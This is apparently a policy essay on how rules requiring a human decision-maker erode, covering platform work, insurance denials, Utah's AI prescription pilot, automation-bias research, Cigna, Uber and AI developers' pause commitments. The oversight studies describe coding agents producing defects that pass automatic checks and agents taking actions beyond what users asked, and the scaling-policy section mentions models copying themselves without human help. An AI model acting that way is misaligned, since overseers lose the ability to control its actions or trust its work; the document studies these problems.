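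Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the EU Platform Work Directive into national law. Germany almost certainly missed the deadline. Its government had published no draft by 28 September, three days after the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The law firm CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's options, cites the EU's estimate that the directive would help more than 28 million people and notes that unions and employers disagree about how to regulate platform work.

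A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so until Germany implements this one, a courier in Berlin cannot sue a delivery app for breaching Article 10(5). The courier can rely on Article 22, ask a court to read existing German law in line with the directive, or claim compensation from the German state for implementing it late. The European Commission can also take Germany to court. For now, whether a human must decide depends on where the courier works. Unions have a reason to defend the rule, but some countries have yet to enact it, so it is too early to say whether it will hold.

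### Clinicians and insurance denials

American health insurers often require approval before a patient receives treatment, a step called prior authorization. Software can compare the request with the insurer's criteria and recommend an answer. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows these tools but bars insurers from denying coverage based on an algorithm alone (Macasero, 2025, *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*). Insurers in the state were denying about a quarter of all claims.

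Other states followed quickly. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) counted six such laws by August of that year, in Arizona, California, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska and North Dakota. KFF Health News also listed Texas and Illinois. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* covers the latest laws.

These laws differ in what the clinician must do. Some only forbid using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial, a rule a clinician could satisfy by clicking "confirm". Arizona legislators began with a bill about AI, but the law they passed applies whether or not AI is used. According to the American Medical Association, a medical director must now review each denial individually and use independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. This wording is better because it also covers a doctor who signs whatever a junior employee has prepared.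 ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Regulators have some ways to check on insurers. Alabama requires insurers to certify every year that their AI does not rely on group data sets or discriminate, and that they monitor its accuracy, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Maryland requires quarterly reports of denials, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a significant rise, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. These reports would show a sudden rise even if a doctor had signed every denial.

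State laws do not reach the health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law stops states from regulating them. These plans cover most Americans with insurance through work. In December 2025 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warns that the order could weaken enforcement and push states towards laws that insurers can satisfy more easily.

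Insurers would gain a lot from automating denials, so small gains from automation cannot explain these laws. The influence of doctors is a better explanation. Doctors lose time and income to denials, have strong professional bodies, and in this case share their patients' interest. However, the oldest of these laws is less than two years old.

### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Starting in January 2027, Utah's insurance law SB 319 requires anyone who reviews a denial to use independent medical judgment. Yet Utah has also allowed an AI system to do something that previously only licensed professionals could do.

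A 2024 statute created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed text despite its title. The state's licensing division promised not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice. In return, the company accepted these limits:

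- The software may renew existing prescriptions from an agreed list, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.
- It must verify the patient's identity and check the prescription against a national pharmacy database.
- It must ask about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and refer difficult cases to a doctor.
- Patients must learn at the start that they are dealing with AI, and pharmacists must learn that AI issued the renewal.

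Doctors' supervision loosens in three phases. The table's last column applies the 3/*n* calculation from automatic landing to the number of patients in each phase.

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review | Rate of serious errors that a perfect record could not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal | Up to 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards, for every renewal | Up to 0.3% |
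| Three | Everyone after that | Monthly sample of 5–10% | Depends on the number sampled |

If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerously wrong, the first 1,250 would have a 29% chance of containing no such case. The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. Utah was stricter with its second company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

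Doctronic argues that its software should be compared with ordinary practice, in which clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. This is a fair point, and early data partly support it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. But Utah approved the pilot before it had data on renewals. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the company's main study tested diagnosis instead. The article also quotes Alan Smith, a family doctor and head of Utah's Medical Licensing Board, who says he often finds after six months that a patient's condition has changed. Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July.

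The medical profession opposed the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the state made it, and 11 of its 14 members called for a suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because doctors were still approving each renewal, and it reminded the board that its role was advisory. The American College of Physicians, which has 163,000 members, also urged strong safeguards. An organised group protects a ban only if it has a say in the exceptions. Doctors helped to win the insurance laws in open votes, but in Utah an office could waive the licensing rule by contract, without a vote.

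Under both the insurance law and the pilot, software may approve a request but a person handles refusals, since Doctronic's system passes doubtful cases to a doctor. This protects patients well in insurance, where a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, but in the pilot a wrong renewal can injure the patient.

### Who answers for a harmful renewal

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner apixaban, which was on the original list, develops a stomach ulcer and does not mention it. The software renews the prescription, and the patient bleeds badly.

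The agreement preserves every legal remedy the patient had before. It makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and requires the company to protect the two state offices against claims. But the licensing division has promised not to discipline a doctor whose name is on the renewal and who never deals with the patient. This largely removes professional discipline, so the patient must rely on a lawsuit.

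It is unclear how a court would decide such a case. It could hold the company to the standard of a careful doctor or treat the software as a defective product, and Doctronic could argue that the patient concealed the ulcer. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said that courts "have not worked that out, mostly because they have not been asked". Doctronic says that it has malpractice insurance for its AI, and the state has had the company revise its terms to clarify liability. During phase one, the patient can at least point to the doctor who approved the renewal. In phase three, most cases have no such doctor, so the question of the company's liability matters most then.

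By the three tests, this is erosion by exception, though the exception has an end date. A written rule required a licensed human, as the Vienna Convention required a driver. For chosen companies, Utah replaced that rule with conditional permission and disclosure duties. The office can cancel the agreement at any time for any reason, and may extend it only once, by up to a year. Cancelling will become politically harder as more patients and hospitals depend on such services. By October 2026 four companies had pilots, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on (Bruce 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The state has asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 more proposals.

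## What the responsible human does in practice

Utah let software renew prescriptions partly because doctors would check its work, and most rules in other fields also rely on a person at some point. Holding that person responsible is fair only if they can influence the result, and it protects others only if they use that influence. Researchers have studied for decades how people check machines, and journalists and judges have examined what reviewers did at Cigna and Uber.

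### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's result and discount evidence against it. It causes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. A loan officer who confirms the machine's refusal to lend to the baker, without noticing that the unpaid debt belongs to a stranger, has made an error of commission.

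Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green found weaknesses in all three approaches:

- Restrictions on solely automated decisions have little effect in courts and child welfare agencies, where a person usually makes the final decision already.
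- Discretion often makes decisions worse. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges frequently overrode a program's advice to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.
- None of the policies defined "meaningful". Many regulators recommend explaining the algorithm to the reviewer, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

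Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green concluded that oversight policies give false reassurance and make it easier to adopt flawed systems, but accepted that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate. A person may therefore predict better with an algorithm than alone and still be a poor safeguard against its errors.

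People do not always defer to machines. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier way of deciding, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### Experiments on advice and on agents

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) provides the best recent evidence against exaggerating automation bias. In its experiment, 1,592 members of the public and a smaller group of cadets from West Point, the US military academy, identified something on their own, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The public switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

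Committing to an answer before seeing the machine's probably helped the participants. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people agree more readily with a decision they see before forming their own, a tendency called anchoring. A loan officer usually sees the score first. The experiment also measured only errors of commission.

Motivation and effort also affect whether people correct a machine's mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake or expertise in the task, while all four that found no bias tested experts on realistic work. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to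 correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

Supervising an AI agent is harder than checking a score, because the supervisor must follow a chain of actions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite a defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Many actively checked the code, but they ran generic checks that could not expose the defect, or found evidence of it and misread it. A log of a reviewer's activity is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the review.

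Reliable agents may make the problem worse. In earlier interviews for the same research, one person said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Better displays do not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. This is a problem for an attribution rule because a confident reviewer is more willing to sign.

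*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people could control an agent better by setting rules beforehand. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for matters such as spending money and deleting things.

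The group whose members set their own rules did worst. Its 35 members faced 245 overreaching actions in total and let 148 through, about 60%. They had set most of their rules to "ask", so the agent often requested approval, and they personally approved 133 of the 148. People who were asked to approve each action separately blocked about 20 percentage points more but still let about 40% through. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the difference.

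Approval is also an unreliable sign of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that someone who keeps approving an agent's requests may be tired rather than content.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PXDX that checked whether the company accepted the test on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. This matching needed no AI. If the test was not on the accepted list, the system marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a company doctor, who signed refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said.

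Cigna's doctors signed 300,000 refusals over two months in 2022. At 1.2 seconds per claim, this took 100 hours in total. The table shows how many doctors Cigna would have needed to handle the same claims at slower speeds, if each doctor worked 320 hours over the two months.

| Time per claim | Claims per hour | Total hours | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 3,000 | 100 | 0.3 |
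| 2 minutes, enough to skim a summary | 30 | 10,000 | 31 |
| 10 minutes, enough to read a short file | 6 | 50,000 | 156 |
| 30 minutes, enough for a complicated case | 2 | 150,000 | 469 |

One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about a week of full-time work, whereas spending ten minutes reading each file would have taken about ten years.

Real review would also have changed which claims Cigna could save money by refusing. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor involved, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been less expensive to pay for cheap tests. A duty to review each refusal properly therefore protects patients even when the reviewer's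 decisions are no better than the software's, because it makes refusing a cheap claim cost more than paying it.

Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal these refusals. At that rate, patients would have challenged about 15,000 of the 300,000, and no doctor would have opened the files for the other 285,000. One patient who persisted was a doctor, and Cigna had refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

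Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system existed to speed up payment and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures.

If ProPublica's account is right, automation bias explains little of what happened. The doctors signed each refusal as the responsible humans, but they did not have the patient's records in front of them, so they were not weighing the records and then trusting the software too much. The company also sent them a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

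### Uber's risk team in Kraków

The drivers who won against Uber in Amsterdam in 2023 had sued for the data behind the closure of their accounts. The dispute depended on whether Uber's software had made the decisions alone. Uber said that its software only flagged cases for a specialised team to investigate, and that two employees had to agree before closing an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq.

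The appeal court overturned that finding in April 2023, judging the review little more than symbolic, according to the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that there were no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's risk team in Kraków had contacted a driver and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. The court treated the decisions as solely automated and ordered Uber to give the drivers access to the data behind them. It rejected Uber's argument that it could withhold the workings of its fraud software as a trade secret. In October 2023 a court imposed a penalty of €584,000 on Uber for failing to comply, according to Eurofound.

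Both courts considered the same description of the procedure. The lower court accepted it, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the team had followed the procedure in a way that could affect the outcome. Under an attribution rule, the courts would not have needed to ask this, because Uber would have been responsible either way. But the drivers' right to an explanation depended on the answer.

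In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022, in a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The problem was a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. Uber said that suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber has appealed.

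### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the damage to the person's reputation protects the system's.

Elish's main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure the aircraft's speed. Without speed readings, the autopilot switched off. So did the software that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high.

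One pilot pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to push it down. The pilots could not feel each other's control sticks, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose rose far enough, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again, so the correct action restarted the warning. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

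French investigators blamed a combination of causes, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up on this model and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish argues that certification encouraged the focus on the crew. An autopilot that hands over control in the specified way has worked as certified, so only the human seems to have failed. The rule that makes the pilot in command responsible for the flight also encourages a focus on the crew.

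The pilots made a basic mistake, and Elish does not deny it. But punishing or retraining a crew does not replace a faulty tube on the next aircraft.

Elish was writing about public blame rather than legal liability, but both can fall on the same person. In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The driver had been looking down. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled whenever that software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

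Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer took most of the blame. The operators could not have seen that anything was wrong, and investigators had months to find the software error before the story became public.

### Responsibility further up

Clerks, pilots and safety drivers rarely choose the systems they supervise. Managers decide which product to buy, how many cases a reviewer must clear and whether anyone audits the results, so a rule that holds managers responsible may work even if no one can check every decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition for responsibility that philosophers call tracing, which requires that the system's behaviour lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it. Managers often meet this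 condition better than the people supervising the system.

Yan's experiment indirectly supports this view. The designer of the permission system changed the share of overreach that people blocked by 20 percentage points, without replacing any of them. Green also reports that asking reviewers to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice can improve results, and an employer can impose that order of work while a clerk cannot.

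Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in an experiment published in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Detroit's police department is an example at the level of an organisation. It arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. According to Green, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the companies behind the software blamed its users. Williams sued the city, which settled in 2024 for $300,000. The city also agreed to three changes that disciplining the detective had not produced: to stop arresting people based on a facial recognition match alone, to train officers on the technology's flaws and to audit past cases.

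The Uber fine is weaker evidence. Uber has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). But the incidents ended in 2022, four years before the fine, so the investigation or the drivers' lawsuits may have influenced Uber more than the fine did.

Cigna is the best argument against expecting too much from managers. Its executives had the influence that the reply requires, and they used it to remove the review from the process. One former executive said that they had wondered whether such fast refusals were legal, and that the company's lawyers had approved them. Managers have a reason to improve a system when its errors cost the company money, but Cigna's wrong refusals mostly cost patients money.

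Green therefore wants responsibility to begin before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to justify its choice in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and could not proceed until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. The burden of proof would fall on the agency, just as aviation regulators place it on those who want to use automatic landing.

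### How regulators test for meaningful involvement

Under the European regulators' 2018 guidelines, reviewers should have the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant information. In the UK, draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office under the new Articles 22A to 22D would require reviewers to have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. They would have to review each decision actively before it applies to the person, and occasional spot checks would not be enough. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026.

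The Dutch authority also considers timing important. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed Uber's decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

Cigna's refusals were not subject to these European tests, but they show which tests do the work.

| Test | Cigna's doctors, as ProPublica describes them | Uber's risk team, in the 2023 case |
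|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Yes, formally | Yes, according to Uber |
| Competence | Qualified doctors | Specialised staff, according to Uber |
| Considers the relevant information | No, the file stayed closed | Not shown, and the drivers had no hearing |
| Reviews before the decision applies | Signed beforehand, without a review | Uber first blocked accounts temporarily |
| Evidence of real review | A scorecard of cases cleared | None that satisfied the court |

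A company can meet the tests of authority and competence by hiring well-qualified people and giving them a button to override the system. The other tests depend on what those people do each day, which is harder for a regulator to see.

Under some guidance, a reviewer who almost never disagrees with the software is evidence of a solely automated decision. A low rate of disagreement is a reasonable warning sign, but a higher rate is a poor target. Suppose a program gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong. A perfect reviewer would overrule it in those 20 cases, or 2%. A careless reviewer who overruled it in 100 cases at random would correct about two mistakes and spoil about 98 good decisions, yet would appear more independent because their overrule rate would be five times as high.

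Regulators could instead measure how many errors reviewers catch. Airports do this with X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to the scans of ordinary bags, and Dissanayake and colleagues did something similar by hiding defects in working code. An auditor could add 100 wrongly refused claims to an insurer's queue and count how many the doctors caught, since doctors who never opened the files would catch them only by chance.

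## AI developers' promises to pause and the US state laws that followed

Most rules on machine decisions bind the organisation that uses the machine, such as a bank, an airline or an insurer. Since 2023 some AI developers have also set rules for themselves about when they may train or release a model. Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. Legislators in California and New York similarly proposed barring developers from releasing dangerous models, but those states' laws now mainly require developers to publish their plans and report serious incidents.

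### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, or if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

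Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the next level. The promise covered training as well as release, because someone could steal a dangerous model even if the company never released it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

The pause depended on tests that Anthropic planned to run after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the level it considered dangerous. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of triggering one test and grow fourfold before the next. That one would trigger at about two-thirds of the dangerous level (4 ÷ 6), and training would stop until the safeguards were ready.

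The company also tried to rule out the obvious excuses for not pausing. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. It expected to loosen its commitments substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

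This was a written, dated rule, so it passes the first test for erosion. But Anthropic wrote it for itself, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. The board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors.

Anthropic adjusted the policy several times before rewriting it. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one field to provide the sixfold margin, which its methods could not predict with confidence. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The same revision turned the threshold for self-copying into a "checkpoint" that called for further evaluation but no longer for level 3 safeguards, because Anthropic now thought the ability less dangerous at that level than it had assumed. In May 2025,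 the month it first applied level 3 safeguards, the company stopped requiring them to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. That month's version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds in its policy. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's version history that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than the company liked. Nobody can measure how close a model is to a dangerous ability in the way that engineers can state in feet how much height an autopilot might lose.

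### What the February 2026 version requires

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are strict. For example, a developer whose models could automate AI research should be able to argue convincingly that no malicious employee, including the chief executive, could use those models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

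Anthropic retained some promises to delay, which depend on what its competitors do. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The table shows what each version promises if Anthropic's safeguards are not ready for such a model.

| Anthropic's competitive position | Version of 2023 | Version of February 2026 |
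|---|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a comparable model | Pause | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A competitor with a comparable model has weak safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay |

A promise to pause would matter most in the situation in the last row, because that is when a company is most tempted to hurry.

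Anthropic replaced the general promise mainly with requirements to publish its safety goals and risk assessments. It must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals it describes as "not hard commitments". Every three to six months it must also publish a Risk Report explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. In the report, it must acknowledge when a model poses a high risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must approve it too.

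Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers highly capable models and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers publish their criticisms but cannot block a release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July and was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

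By the three tests, this is a clear case of erosion into disclosure. Anthropic may now do something it had promised not to do, as long as it publishes its reasons.

### The company's reasons and its critics'

Anthropic (2026) published its reasons on the day of the change. Its main reason was that if one developer paused while others with weak protections continued, those others would set the pace of development and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

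Other reasons concerned evidence and politics. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. This left Anthropic with a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act, and the federal government was more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. The strictest safeguards also looked impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable nation-states was "currently not possible".

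Anthropic considered defining the higher levels in its policy so loosely that it could easily comply but, to its credit, decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It instead withdrew its promise openly, so outsiders could see what they had lost. The French parliament, by contrast, narrowed its ban on automated decisions in 2004 by redefining which contract decisions counted.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". This image from the *Odyssey* fits the critics' case better than the company's. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A promise to pause is useful for the same reason, since a company makes it before the pressure to continue becomes strong.

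Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI developer's safety promises worthless. Their best evidence is the 2023 text, in which Anthropic foresaw that competitors might build dangerous models and ruled that out as an excuse.

But the promise did have effects. Anthropic says it pushed the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic met the level 3 requirements at what it called reasonable cost, but rewrote the policy before reaching levels where it expected much higher costs. The record therefore shows that such a promise can make a developer spend money on safeguards, but not that it can make one stop development.

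### The Seoul commitments and other developers' exceptions

Anthropic had made a similar pledge with 15 other developers in May 2024, when they signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The other signatories included OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government.

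Although the pledge sounds like a ban, each company defines its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", so a company whose model exceeds a threshold can comply by raising it. The pledge also makes no exception for competition, which makes it hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2026 policy. Anthropic could reply that a threshold for intolerable risk may take into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. But the threshold would then rise with the behaviour of the least careful company, so it would not set a firm limit.

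Other leading developers had already reserved this freedom. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

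OpenAI's clause is more demanding because it sets a minimum. But that minimum is relative to another developer's safeguards, so a careless competitor could still lower it.

### California's vetoed ban and its disclosure law

California's legislature tried to make such limits binding in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training a model, developers would have had to put in place a way to shut it down fully. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. From 2026 they would also have needed a yearly independent audit.

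The bar was a standard in Kaplow's sense rather than a bright-line prohibition, because a court would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable. OpenAI opposed the bill. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

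Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) described its main requirements while it was still a bill. Developers must write a safety framework, publish the risk assessments behind their models, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model.

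California's SB 53 added duties in a field that had almost none. It did not erode an existing ban, because the ban in the earlier bill, SB 1047, never became law.

### New York's ban, signed and then removed

New York's legislature also passed a ban. Under section 1421(2) of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it.

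New York governors sometimes sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless lawmakers replaced its text with the text of California's law. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, and lawmakers introduced the agreed changes in January.

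The text Hochul signed still contained the bar on deployment, the National Law Review noted at the time. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original article and replaces it with rules close to California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed the bar. Enforcement will begin in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

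| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Barred | Not barred | Barred | Not barred |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None | None |
| Developer's own safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
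| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

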